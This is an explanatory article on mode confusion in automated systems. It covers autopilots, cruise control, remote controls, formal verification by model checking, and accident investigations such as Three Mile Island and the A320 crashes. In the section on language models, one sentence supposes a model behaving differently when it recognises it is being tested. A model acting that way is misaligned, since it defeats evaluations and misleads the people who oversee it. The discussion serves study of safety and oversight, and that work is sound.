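# Mode confusion: how people judge an automated system's internal state from what it shows

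## What a mode is and what operators can see of it

A mode is an internal state of an automated system that determines how it responds to inputs and what goal it pursues. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes one mode is active but the system is in another. Researchers have studied it most closely in airliners, whose autopilots behave quite differently from one mode to the next, but it also occurs in cars, operating theatres and household electronics. Operators cannot observe the mode directly, so they have to infer it from indicators. An indicator is anything they can perceive and use to infer the mode, such as a lamp, a label, a sound, the system's behaviour or its written output.

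*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes a universal remote that controls a television, a stereo, a video recorder (VCR) and a cable box. To watch a film on tape, the viewer presses "VCR" and then "play". The telephone rings, the viewer presses "mute", and nothing happens. The remote is still in VCR mode, in which "mute" has no effect on the television, so the viewer would have to press "TV" before "mute". The remote has no display, and its mode buttons look the same whichever one was pressed last, so the viewer has to remember which mode it is in.

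Andre and Degani attribute such trouble to designers who keep adding functions to a product without adding a separate control for each, so that one button does several jobs and its effect depends on the mode. This happens in both wristwatches and cockpits, which is why Andre and Degani think cheap household devices are worth studying, even though a mistake with a remote control does little harm.

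### Mode error, mode confusion and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that would be right in the mode the operator thinks the system is in, but is wrong in the actual mode. An example is pressing "mute" on a remote that is in VCR mode while thinking it is in TV mode. Mode confusion is the false belief about the mode, which an operator can hold for a long time before acting on it. An automation surprise happens when the automation does something the operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect.

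Andre and Degani recount a drive of Degani's that contains all of these. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set his cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he overrode the cruise control by pressing the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged, and the car had no indicator to remind him. He was now confused about the mode, but nothing had gone wrong. He then made the mode error by lifting his foot to let the car coast down the exit ramp, which would have been right with the cruise control off. The surprise came when the car slowed to just below 40 and the cruise control took over with a jolt. He lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

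Surprise and mode confusion do not always occur together. An operator who is right about which mode is active can still be surprised, because a part fails or because they don't know what the mode does. A confused operator may never discover the mistake if they do nothing that the mode affects. If Degani had braked before the ramp, he would have disengaged the cruise control and driven home without learning that he had been wrong about the mode. A count of surprises can therefore overstate or understate the number of mode confusions.

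Writers use these terms inconsistently. Andre and Degani call "automation surprises" a common but ill-defined phrase. Rosenkrans (2008), writing about an American government and industry working group on flight deck automation, quotes a description of mode confusion that covers both crews who believe they are in a different mode from the actual one and crews who do not fully understand how the automation behaves in certain modes. These problems need different remedies. A larger label might help a crew who misread the mode, but not a crew who read it correctly and do not know what it means. It seems better to keep "mode confusion" for the false belief and to treat the second problem as a gap in mode awareness, which means knowing the present mode, how the system behaves in it, and what will change it.

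### From text editors to cockpits

The idea of a mode error began with word processing. Larry Tesler, a programmer at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s, defined a mode in 1981 as a lasting state of the interface that belongs to no particular object and whose only role is to "place an interpretation on operator input". Tesler explains in *A Personal History of Modeless Text Editing and Cut/Copy-Paste* that many editors of the time used plain letter keys to enter text in text mode and to give commands in command mode. A user who typed a sentence in command mode issued a string of commands, sometimes with disastrous results. Commands that put the verb first required another mode, because after "delete" the program had to wait for the user to point at something.

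Tesler wanted to get rid of modes. In Gypsy, the editor that he and Tim Mott finished in 1975, the user selected the text first and then cut it, so the program never had to wait for the rest of a command. He made an exception for graphics programs. He thought a mode such as holding a paintbrush could be good if it fit a familiar metaphor and the program showed the current mode where the user was almost certain to be looking.

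The psychologist Donald Norman included mode errors in a general theory of mistakes in *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), which drew on about 1,000 recorded incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the system was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. According to Norman, the user had a sound intention, chose the right action for it and carried it out properly, but misjudged the situation. This suggests why users have trouble catching their own mode errors, since their movements go exactly as planned. Norman already named aircraft autopilots and digital watches among the devices on which the meaning of a display or button depends on the mode.

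Tesler's definition covers only how a system interprets input. But an autopilot, unlike a text editor, keeps acting when nobody touches the controls, and its mode also determines what the aircraft does then. The definition at the start of this section therefore includes the goal that the system pursues.

### Cockpit automation and modes that change by themselves

An autopilot moves an aircraft's control surfaces to reach or hold a target such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. An autothrottle, which regulators also call autothrust, sets engine power. Either can control speed, the autothrottle by changing power and the autopilot by raising or lowering the nose, so the two have to divide the work. The flight management system is a computer that pilots can program to guide the aircraft along a route from takeoff through landing. Flight mode annunciations are the short texts on a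 pilot's main display that name the active and armed modes of the autopilot and autothrottle. An armed mode becomes active automatically when a condition is met, such as the aircraft reaching the radio beam that leads to the runway.

All this equipment gives pilots a wide choice. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, counted at least five ways to change altitude, at different levels of automation, each better suited to some circumstances than others. Pilots must therefore know what every mode does, how to switch smoothly between modes, and which one is active, and they tend to need this knowledge most when they are already busy.

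Sarter and Woods argued that the older concept of mode error no longer covered the errors people made with automated systems. Earlier research had dealt with simple devices that changed only when the user did something, at a pace the user chose. With such a device, such as a text editor, losing track of the mode did no harm until the user acted. A flight management system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. These are indirect mode changes, meaning that the operator did not directly command them. Once active, the automation can also carry out long sequences without further input. The supervisor can therefore make an error by doing nothing, for example by leaving an aircraft in a wrong mode in which it may keep descending. Sarter and Woods added such errors of omission to the familiar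 errors of commission.

Some indirect changes are harder to spot because they follow from something the pilot did for another reason. Sarter and Woods give the example of OPEN DESCENT, a mode in which the engines go to idle, the autopilot holds speed by adjusting the nose, and any altitude limits programmed for the descent no longer apply. A pilot can select it by pulling the altitude knob after choosing a lower altitude. Pulling the speed knob while in another mode, EXPEDITE, also activates it. It also becomes active if the pilot merely chooses a lower altitude while the automation is in its altitude acquisition phase, within 200 feet of the previous target. Sarter and Woods infer that the crew of the airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 entered OPEN DESCENT in this last way without realising it.

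### How an operator arrives at a belief about the mode

For an operator's expectations to match the actual mode, the mode has to produce some indicator, and the operator has to perceive it, interpret it using a mental model, and predict what the system will do next. A mental model is the operator's set of working beliefs about how the system behaves and what makes it change modes. Engineers can describe this behavior exactly as a state machine, a map of states and transitions, but operators' mental models are rougher.

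The remote control has no mode indicator. Some systems have one, but it is easy to misread. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner on which pilots enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent through the same display. The two targets look almost the same there, although "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" are hard to confuse when spoken. The pilot has to check a separate mode indication to know which target the automation will follow.

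Operators who perceive the indicator correctly must still interpret it; Sarter and Woods call the indications a kind of raw data. A pilot who reads OPEN DESCENT has learned little without also knowing that the engines will idle and that the programmed altitude limits no longer apply. Partly because of their simulator experiment with airline pilots, Sarter and Woods blame the combination of faulty mental models and opaque indications.

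Pilots' expectations also affect what they notice. An aircraft seldom changes its behaviour over long stretches of a flight, so pilots check the annunciations when they expect a change rather than watching them continuously. Sarter and Woods suggest that the Bangalore pilot, expecting no change of mode, may not have monitored the annunciations closely and so missed the transition. Mode confusion is therefore partly self-sustaining, because a pilot with a false belief about the mode is less likely to look at the indicator that would correct it.

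The aviation researcher Earl Wiener liked to say that the most common questions on an automated flight deck are what the automation is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, "how in the world did we get into that mode?" Annunciations help most with what the automation is doing now and, by showing the armed modes, with what it will do next. Pilots depend largely on their mental models to understand why.

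### What was commanded, armed, active and achieved

Indicators near the same control can show different things. Suppose a pilot presses the button for the approach mode, which steers the aircraft along the radio beams that lead to the runway. A light that comes on when the pilot presses the button shows what the pilot commanded. One annunciation may then show that the mode is armed and waiting for the beam, and another that it has become active. The pilot reads the position and altitude instruments to tell whether the aircraft is actually on the beam. The pilot may press the button without the mode arming, the mode may be armed but not active, and the aircraft may be off the beam while the mode is active.

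The button light is a proxy indicator of the active mode, meaning that it shows something correlated with the mode rather than the mode itself. Behaviour can also be a proxy. At 60 miles per hour, Degani's car behaved just as it would have with no speed set, and the difference became apparent only during the slowdown on the ramp. People are tempted to rely on a proxy because it is right most of the time.

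The most common proxy for a system's mode is the position of the selector switch, and American regulators address it explicitly. The certification rule for airliners, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires manufacturers to indicate the current mode of operation, including armed modes, transitions and reversions (a reversion is a fall back to another mode, often a more basic one), and it rules out switch position as a means of indication. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s guidance to manufacturers, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014), is worded slightly less strictly and rejects the switch only as the sole means. The reason is that a switch shows which mode was requested, and the system may not have entered it. The FAA therefore wants a mode's failure to engage or arm to be apparent to the pilot, and it asks for a prompt indication whenever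 the automation departs from what the pilot commanded.

Manufacturers separate armed from active modes mainly by colour and position. In Garmin's avionics, according to the manual page *Flight Director Modes*, armed modes appear in white and active ones in green. When an armed mode becomes active, its label moves to the active field and shows in inverse green and black for ten seconds. A flashing amber label marks the loss of sensor or navigation data that a mode needs, after which the system reverts to a default mode. Although such labels show the mode directly, the FAA warns, based on service experience, that annunciation alone may be too unclear or not compelling enough to make a crew notice a change, especially under high workload.

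### Cars and language models

Driver assistance puts similar demands on people who have had far less training than pilots. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes a system as Level 2 if it steers and controls speed while the driver must constantly watch the road and be ready to act. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but has to take over on request. At Level 4, the system doesn't need a human ready to take over within its operating conditions. One car can offer both Level 2 and Level 3. On a quiet motorway they can feel the same, because in both the wheel turns by itself and the car stays in its lane, so drivers can't reliably tell from the car's behaviour whether they have to watch the road.

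A language model is a neural network that produces text, a fragment at a time, in response to the text it receives. Nobody has a complete list of its internal states. Users see the model's answer, and some products also show its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, or a summary of that text. Many products also display labels, such as the name of the model or of a reasoning setting. Users cannot see the activations, the numbers computed inside the network while it processes an input. Researchers with access to the activations can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from them. One such property is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that someone is testing it. A model that behaved differently when it recognised a test than it did in ordinary use would have something very like a mode.

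An autopilot differs from a neural network in that engineers defined its modes and can list them, so someone can judge which ones matter to the crew. The FAA depends on this when it allows manufacturers to leave certain sub-modes off the display, such as the step from capturing a runway's radio beam to tracking it. But it wants altitude capture displayed, because a pilot's actions may have different effects during that short phase. Training produced a neural network's internal states, and nobody specified them one by one. They may overlap or come in degrees, and a probe tests only for a property that a researcher has already thought of. "Mode" is therefore an analogy when applied to these states, and engineers have no list against which to check an indicator. The settings of an AI product are modes in the full sense, because engineers decide which model handles a request and with what options.

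## Formal analysis of when a display leaves the mode undetermined

Engineers can sometimes work out from a design alone whether an operator could lose track of the mode. They describe the machine as a set of states and a set of events, with a rule that gives the next state for each state and event. Some events are operator actions, such as pressing a button, and others happen without the operator, such as the aircraft reaching an altitude. The display is a function *d* that maps each state *q* to what the operator sees, *d(q)*.

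If *d* gives the same picture for two states, the operator can't tell them apart by looking. Degani's cruise control had no indicator, so "off" and "engaged but overridden by the accelerator" looked identical. He could have told them apart by history, if he had remembered setting a speed and never cancelling it. History works only if the operator starts from the right state, notices every transition and applies the right rule to each. After one missed transition, the operator may reason correctly from the wrong state for the rest of the drive. Later behaviour can also reveal the state, as it did on the exit ramp, but sometimes only through the surprise the operator needed to avoid.

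Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, treat the machine as a black box and count two states as different only if its future behaviour may differ depending on which one it is in. Internal differences that never affect behaviour therefore cannot cause mode confusion, and a display needs to distinguish two states only if their future behaviour differs in a way the operator cares about.

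What an operator needs to know about a machine's state depends on the task. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000) show this in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* with a five-state machine. When the user triggers an event in state 1, the machine goes to state 2 if condition C1 is true and to state 3 if it is false. From state 2 it goes immediately to state 5. From state 3 it also reaches state 5, but condition C2 determines whether it stops in state 4 first. A user who only wants to reach state 5 needs no display, since every route leads there. A user who has to reach state 5 through state 3 must know before acting whether C1 is false, but can ignore C2.

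If the display omits C1, even a user who understands the machine perfectly cannot be sure of doing this task. If the display shows C1 but the user doesn't know that C1 affects the route, the extra light doesn't help. Either the display or the user's model can be inadequate on its own, so an analyst has to check them together.

### Building the composite model

In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) check whether a display leaves the mode undetermined by running the machine and a model of the user side by side. In their small example, the machine has states 1 to 5, while the user model has only three states, A, B and C. The user can observe four of the machine's events but not a fifth, labelled µ.

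The composite model consists of pairs, each with a machine state and a user state, and it begins at 1A. The analyst considers each event that can occur when the machine is in state 1. If the user can observe the event, the analyst finds the same event in the user model at A and updates both states. For example, an event that takes the machine from 1 to 2 and the user from A to B adds the pair 2B. If the event is µ, which the user cannot observe, only the machine state changes, so if µ takes the machine from 2 to 3, the pair 2B leads to 3B. The analyst repeats this from every new pair until no more appear.

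The example reaches eleven of the fifteen conceivable pairs of user and machine states. User state B occurs with all five machine states, and machine state 3 with all three user states. This need not be a fault, because a user model is supposed to be simpler than the machine and may group states together where the difference doesn't matter to the task. The analyst therefore checks the pairs for certain faults.

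In an error state, the machine is in a different condition from the one in the user model, and the task requires the user to distinguish the two. In a blocking state, the machine can undergo an observable event that the user model doesn't contain, so the user can't follow it. Bredereke and Lankenau report that Heymann and Degani also look for augmenting states, in which the user model contains an event that the machine cannot undergo.

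The household examples from the previous section fit these definitions. Suppose a driver wrongly thinks that pressing the accelerator cancels the cruise control, as braking does. The car and the driver's model both start at "off", and setting a speed takes both to "on". Pressing the accelerator takes the car to "overridden" but the driver's model back to "off". This pair of states is an error state. It is also a blocking state, because the cruise control can take over again when the car slows down, and the driver's model has no such event. The viewer who pressed "mute" with the remote in VCR mode was in an augmenting state, because "mute" had an effect in the viewer's model but not on the actual remote.

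Degani and Heymann then applied the method to part of an airliner's autopilot. They worked out the machine's behaviour from extensive tests in a flight simulator and took the user model from the aircraft's manual. They examined altitude capture, the phase in which the autopilot levels the aircraft off at the altitude the pilot has selected. If the pilot selects a new altitude during capture, the autopilot changes to vertical speed mode, in which the aircraft climbs or descends at a set rate. The autopilot may or may not still have an altitude at which to stop the climb or descent.

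According to the manual, the outcome depends on how the new altitude compares with the aircraft's current altitude, but on the actual machine it depends on how it compares with the altitude at which capture began. In a climb, the machine keeps a limit if the new altitude is above the one at which capture began, and otherwise climbs without a limit. A pilot who relies on the manual and selects an altitude between the capture point and the current altitude will therefore predict the wrong outcome, so the resulting pair is an error state.

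Correcting the manual wouldn't be enough. The memorandum by Degani and colleagues lists what the pilot can read from the panel and the main display: the selected altitude, the vertical speed setting, the active mode and the current altitude. The altitude at which capture began isn't on the list, so even a pilot who knew the right rule would have to see the annunciation change and remember the altitude at that moment.

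One crew's report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System describes the transition in flight. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and passing 26,500 when a controller cleared it down to 24,000. The autopilot was already in capture, so when the first officer selected 24,000, the altitude limit disappeared and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until the aircraft was at 28,500 feet and the controller asked for their altitude. The incident doesn't quite match the error state. Because 24,000 feet was below both the current altitude and the altitude where capture began, the pilots could have predicted the outcome correctly from the manual's rule, but they missed it.

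### Rushby's analysis of "kill the capture"

A computer can do this comparison much faster. A model checker is a program that tests whether a stated property holds in every state a described system can reach. If it doesn't, the program prints the sequence of events that led to the failure. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied one to an incident in an MD-88 airliner simulator. The incident was one of five altitude deviations in a NASA study of 22 airline crews.

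The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain selected 5,000 feet, which armed the altitude capture, and chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet he switched to a mode that holds airspeed in the climb. Three seconds later the autopilot entered another mode, ALT CAP, to begin levelling off, and this disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode, now with no altitude at which to stop. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet he said, "Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

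His diagnosis was wrong, since the capture had armed and then disarmed. The only sign that the aircraft could now climb without limit was that "ALT" had disappeared from one window of the annunciator.

Rushby's description of the autopilot uses only two variables, the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, ALT CAP or altitude hold) and whether capture is armed. Six events can change them. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press the capture button, and the aircraft can near or reach the selected altitude. The mental model has a single variable, which Rushby calls ideal capture. The pilot turns it on with the capture button, and it stays on until the pilot turns it off or the aircraft reaches the altitude. The model leaves out ALT CAP because a pilot could reasonably take that mode for a detail of how the aircraft levels off.

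The property to check is that the pilot expects a level-off exactly when the aircraft is going to perform one:

*ideal capture = (capture armed or pitch mode is ALT CAP)*

The model checker found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. In that violation, the pilot arms capture, the aircraft comes near the altitude, and the pilot selects vertical speed, which are the essential steps of the incident. Nancy Leveson, a researcher in system safety, and Everett Palmer, who had reported the incident, had already proposed a repair that keeps capture armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude. Rushby added the repair to his model, ran the check again, and found further trouble.

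| Version of the autopilot | Events that break the match | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| As first modelled | Arm capture; come near the altitude; select vertical speed | The pilot expects a level-off, but the aircraft climbs without limit |
| Capture stays armed until level-off | Arm capture; select altitude hold | The pilot thinks capture is still armed, but altitude hold has disarmed it |
| Altitude hold suspends capture without disarming it | Arm capture; come near the altitude; press the capture button again | The pilot thinks capture is off, but the aircraft still levels off |
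| The capture button does nothing during ALT CAP | None | The two models agree in all 7 reachable states |

Leveson and Palmer's specification, which they had examined by hand, also contained the conflict with altitude hold. They had warned that their repair might violate other goals of the system, but they had not reported this conflict. The example suggests that a designer who fixes one surprise should check the whole design again, because the fix changes what other buttons do.

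The last repair is weaker than its clean result suggests. Rushby disabled the capture button during ALT CAP in both models, so the pilot in the model also knows that the button is disabled. A real pilot would have to keep track of ALT CAP to know this, and the original mental model could leave that mode out. Rushby says that the best resolution is not obvious.

He also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief about capture at any moment. The belief then failed to match the machine's state in many circumstances. Rushby next gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot reset the belief to match the light before every action. With the button still disabled during ALT CAP, the model checker found no case where a pilot action left the belief and the machine's state mismatched. So a good display can make up for poor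 memory if the pilot looks at it before every action. Pilots might not do this, because Sarter and Woods describe them as checking the annunciations mainly when they expect a change.

Rushby presents this analysis as a demonstration and says he has no idea whether his description matches the real MD-88 autopilot. The description also allows some physically impossible sequences, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. Allowing them can produce false alarms but can't hide a violation of the kind he checks for, because a more realistic description would only remove sequences.

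### Mode confusion as a failed refinement

Rushby requires the pilot's model and the machine to agree exactly on whether the aircraft will level off. Bredereke and Lankenau think this is stricter than necessary, because a user who knows that either of two things may happen isn't surprised by either. For example, someone who dials a telephone number expects a ringing tone or an engaged tone, and would be surprised by silence but not by either tone.

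They express this with refinement, a relation that computer scientists use to check an implementation against its specification. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), in which *s* is a trace and *X* is a set of events that the system may refuse after *s*. A system *P* refines a specification *S* when

*traces(P) ⊆ traces(S)* and *failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)*.

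In other words, *P* does nothing that *S* rules out and never refuses anything that *S* guarantees.

Bredereke and Lankenau treat the user's mental model as the specification. They reduce both the machine and the mental model to what matters for safety, and they translate the machine's events into what the user perceives, since a user may not hear a tone or see an obstacle. A mode confusion exists if and only if the machine as the user perceives it does not refine what the user expects to perceive. They call a mismatch unrelated to safety an automation surprise but not a mode confusion.

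A user may discover late that their mental model is wrong. In one illustration, the machine has four modes and the user's model has only three. The model stops matching the machine's state at the second input but still predicts the correct outputs until the fourth, so in between the user has no evidence that their belief about the state is false.

Because the relation runs in only one direction, a user who thought every behaviour was possible could never have a mode confusion under this definition, since any machine would meet those expectations. That user would still have no idea what the machine was about to do, and so, in the terms of the previous section, would lack mode awareness without having a mode confusion. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that a user who must keep many alternatives in mind may soon lose track of them, but they count that as a separate cause of error.

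The paper tests the definition on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that automatically steers around obstacles while the user points a joystick. It describes the mental model of only one user, Lankenau, who had read the wheelchair's source code but, according to the paper, did not use that knowledge when driving. The specifications of the machine and the mental model totaled about 720 lines, excluding comments, and a check explored on the order of 100,000 states.

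They found the first problem while still writing the specification. In a curve, the back of the wheelchair swings outwards and may approach an obstacle behind the user's head. The wheelchair then changes mode to avoid something the user cannot see. The model checker later found this problem too, along with two that were new to them. One was that the user might move the joystick again before feeling the response to the previous command. They did not consider this serious at 6 kilometres per hour. The other was Lankenau's mistaken belief that the wheels always straightened when the wheelchair stopped. The user can turn them while the wheelchair is stationary, and may need to do so to get around a nearby object.

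The model checker found no further confusions after some corrections, mostly to the user's side of the comparison. Bredereke and Lankenau refreshed Lankenau's knowledge of the steering, added his restricted vision to the model of what he expects to perceive, and assumed that his senses were fast enough. They also proposed a light to help other users see when the wheelchair is avoiding an obstacle. Their proof covers one expert with corrected beliefs, and they say it holds only while those beliefs stay the same.

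### Design features that invite confusion

An analyst can also look for trouble without writing down a mental model. Leveson and her colleagues examine a specification for design features that tend to cause mode errors. Rushby wrote that the list had about 15 items at the time, while Bredereke and Lankenau report six categories:

- ambiguous interfaces, such as a display on which two different targets look alike
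- inconsistent behaviour, where the same action has different effects in similar situations
- indirect mode changes
- lack of appropriate feedback
- limits on the operator's authority, such as protections that override a pilot's command
- unintended side effects of an action

The MD-88 autopilot has at least three of the features on the list. It entered ALT CAP without a command from the pilot, the change also disarmed the capture, and the feedback was the disappearance of a word from the display. Leveson and Palmer found the indirect change and the confusing interaction by reading their specification with the list in mind.

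The list is quick to apply and needs no assumptions about a particular pilot's beliefs, but it cannot settle whether a feature does harm. Automatic levelling off, for example, is an indirect mode change, but it is also why pilots arm altitude capture. Removing every listed feature would remove much of the automation, so the list is more useful for choosing what to examine than for deciding what to change.

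Leveson later developed a broader method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which includes the operator's beliefs. Analysts diagram the people and automatic controllers in a system, with the commands and feedback that pass between them. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, omit it, give it at the wrong time or continue it for too long. They then ask what could lead a controller to do so, and consider a false belief about the mode as one possible cause. On the MD-88, they might ask why a pilot would change the climb rate during altitude capture, and trace this to the belief that the altitude limit still applied. The analysis gives designers scenarios to prevent, but it does not search exhaustively as a model checker does.

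### The objection that nobody thinks like a state machine

All the comparisons of two models assume that an analyst can write down what the operator believes. Bredereke and Lankenau themselves list reasons to doubt this. People learn and forget, so their mental models change. They recall only the knowledge that seems relevant to the task. In an interview, they may sincerely state one belief and then act on another. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson add that people tend to notice what confirms the mode they already have in mind, and a table of transitions does not include this tendency.

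Rushby replies that he is looking for design flaws and isn't trying to describe anyone's psychology. He says it is enough to check the machine against a plausible model, such as one drawn from training materials or suggested by human factors specialists. In another paper, which Bredereke and Lankenau quote, he attributes most reported surprises to automation so poorly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately". Bredereke and Lankenau claim only that a problem found with one imperfect model has some chance of recurring with other people. They say a model taken from training materials is generic but will be relevant to most users of a safety-critical system without further effort.

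These replies work well when the analysis finds a problem. The counterexample is a short list of events that anyone can run on a simulator to see whether the machine behaves that way. It matters little whether any pilot holds exactly the belief in the model, as long as that belief is reasonable. The replies are weaker when the checker finds no error, because a real operator may still have a different mental model, or have the right one but no time to consult it. Rushby grants that his approach does not cover operators who fail to recall the right model or who have too much to attend to. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, likewise describe formal verification as proving things about a suitably scaled model of a system.

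Model checking can't establish Rushby's stronger claim, that most surprises come from designs no one could model correctly, because it is a claim about how often surprises have that cause. Rushby knew about the MD-88 surprise before he modelled it, so the later conflicts, which nobody had described to him, are better evidence that the method can find something new. However, those conflicts arose in a simplified autopilot with repairs that may never have flown.

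### How much an ambiguous lamp should change a belief

The display function assigns each state a fixed indication, so a lamp is either on or off in any given state. Operators usually want to know whether the system is in the right mode, which can include many states, and the lamp may also be lit in some states where the mode is wrong. Its value as evidence then depends on how often it is lit when the mode is right and how often when the mode is wrong.

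An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a system is in the correct mode 98% of the time. A lamp lights in 99% of the cases in which the mode is correct, but also in 60% of the cases in which it is wrong, perhaps because it shows the command and not the result, as a valve lamp at Three Mile Island did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the mode is correct when the lamp is lit is

*(0.98 × 0.99) / (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 0.988.*

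The lit lamp raises the operator's confidence from 98% to about 98.8%. In 10,000 uses, the mode is wrong 200 times, and the lamp is lit in 120 of those cases. An operator who treats a lit lamp as confirmation would miss more than half of the errors.

Experience would not easily correct this habit. The lamp is lit on about 9,822 of the 10,000 occasions, and the mode is correct on 9,702 of those. The lamp therefore seems to be right almost every time, but this is almost entirely because the mode is seldom wrong. A dark lamp deserves far more attention, because 80 of the 178 dark cases are real errors, which lowers the probability that the mode is correct to about 55%.

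A lamp that lights equally often in correct and wrong modes adds nothing, whether that is 50% of the time or 99%. What makes a lit lamp convincing is that it seldom lights when the mode is wrong. If the lamp in the example lit in only 1% of the wrong cases, seeing it lit would raise the operator's confidence to about 99.98%. A designer who improved it from 99% to 100% in the correct cases, and left the 60% alone, would hardly change what a lit lamp is worth. (A dark lamp would then always mean an error.)

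These probabilities cannot come from the state machine. A model checker treats a sequence that crews meet every week the same as one that requires a pilot to turn a wheel a tenth of a second after an automatic mode change. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, say that formal proofs can determine whether human error can ever cause a problem, and they extend the method by adding the probability of the errors. Someone still has to estimate that probability from what operators do. Rushby's counterexample shows that a pilot with a reasonable belief could lose the altitude limit on an autopilot like the one he modelled, but not how often this happens.

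## Accident investigations in which an indicator misled the operators

Accident investigators use the wreckage, recordings and accounts from any survivors to try to reconstruct what the operators believed. Their reports are the best evidence that trained people have acted on false beliefs about a machine's state while indicators of its true state were available. The indicators failed in different ways, and a remedy for one failure often would not fix another.

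### A lamp that showed the command

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed to let steam out. The reactor shut down and the pressure fell. About 13 seconds into the accident, the control system cut the power that held the valve open, but the valve stuck, and cooling water escaped through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

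At Three Mile Island, a lamp on the control panel was lit while a valve's actuator had power. When the power was cut, the lamp went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, traced much of what followed to this belief. The lamp would have gone out whether the valve closed or jammed open, so it gave the operators no evidence of which had happened.

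Other instruments could have shown the operators that the valve was open. The pipe downstream of the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the operators knew that this valve or one near it had been leaking, and they were used to high readings. Pressure in the tank that collected the escaping steam and water also indicated an open valve, but the pressure gauge was behind the main panels.

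A gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. No instrument showed directly how much water covered the reactor core, and the operators took the high reading to mean that the whole system had plenty of water. They cut back the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Eventually, a supervisor who had recently arrived stopped the leak by having a second valve closed in the same line as the relief valve. American regulators later required plants to show the relief valve's position directly.

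### One window for two targets

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg, began its final descent at about 3,300 feet per minute instead of the about 800 the approach called for. The aircraft hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, and 87 of the 96 people on board died, including both pilots.

On the A320, vertical speed and descent angle share one knob and one window. At the time, the window showed "-33" for 3,300 feet per minute and "-3.3" for 3.3 degrees, roughly the angle this approach required. A pilot who dialled in the right angle while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode would have commanded almost exactly the descent the aircraft flew.

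Despite this match, the French commission of inquiry said it could not establish the reason for the descent with certainty. It thought it rather probable that the crew had either confused the vertical modes, by forgetting to switch or switching incorrectly, or set the wrong value, perhaps by unintentionally dialling in a number from their briefing. It did not rule out a fault in the control panel, but thought this highly unlikely. Only the first of these explanations is mode confusion. Later accounts tend to be firmer. Rosenkrans repeats a quotation from the accident report, taken from a website on flight deck automation, that attributes the descent to the crew's belief that they had selected another vertical mode. Without the commission's conclusions, readers could mistake this hypothesis for a finding.

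The commission was more certain about what the crew missed. The vertical speed was about four times what it should have been, the nose was unusually low, the aircraft was gaining speed, and the main display showed the active vertical mode. A late change of approach had left the pilots with a lot to do at once. The airline had not fitted its A320s with a system that warns of approaching terrain. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed in four digits, which makes the two targets much harder to confuse but only helps pilots who look at the window.

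### Mode changes that the crew did not ask for

Indian Airlines Flight 605, another A320, crashed short of the runway at Bangalore on 14 February 1990, killing 92 of the 146 people on board. It was in OPEN DESCENT mode, with the engines at idle. As the pilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path, the aircraft slowed and sank.

Sarter and Woods infer that the crew entered idle/open descent mode without realising it. The official Indian inquiry said that nobody could identify why the mode had engaged, but found that the pilots knew about it by the end. Shortly before the crash, the captain supervising the flight remarked that they had been in idle/open descent all along, and the inquiry blamed the pilots for failing to add power promptly despite knowing this. One of the pilots had switched off his flight director, which displays steering guidance, but the other one stayed on. If both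 had been off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.

Both accounts can be right. The crew may have missed the mode change, noticed it later, and still not realized soon enough that nothing was maintaining their speed. If so, mode confusion came first, followed by a gap in mode awareness.

A pilot can also change one automatic system's mode by adjusting another system. An Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. American investigators quoted by Rosenkrans said the captain may have pulled the autothrottle's speed knob, intentionally or not, while setting a speed. This would have switched the autothrottle from controlling engine speed to controlling airspeed. The autopilot, which had been holding airspeed, would then have reverted to vertical speed mode. It kept raising the nose to maintain the selected climb rate, which the engines could not sustain at that height.

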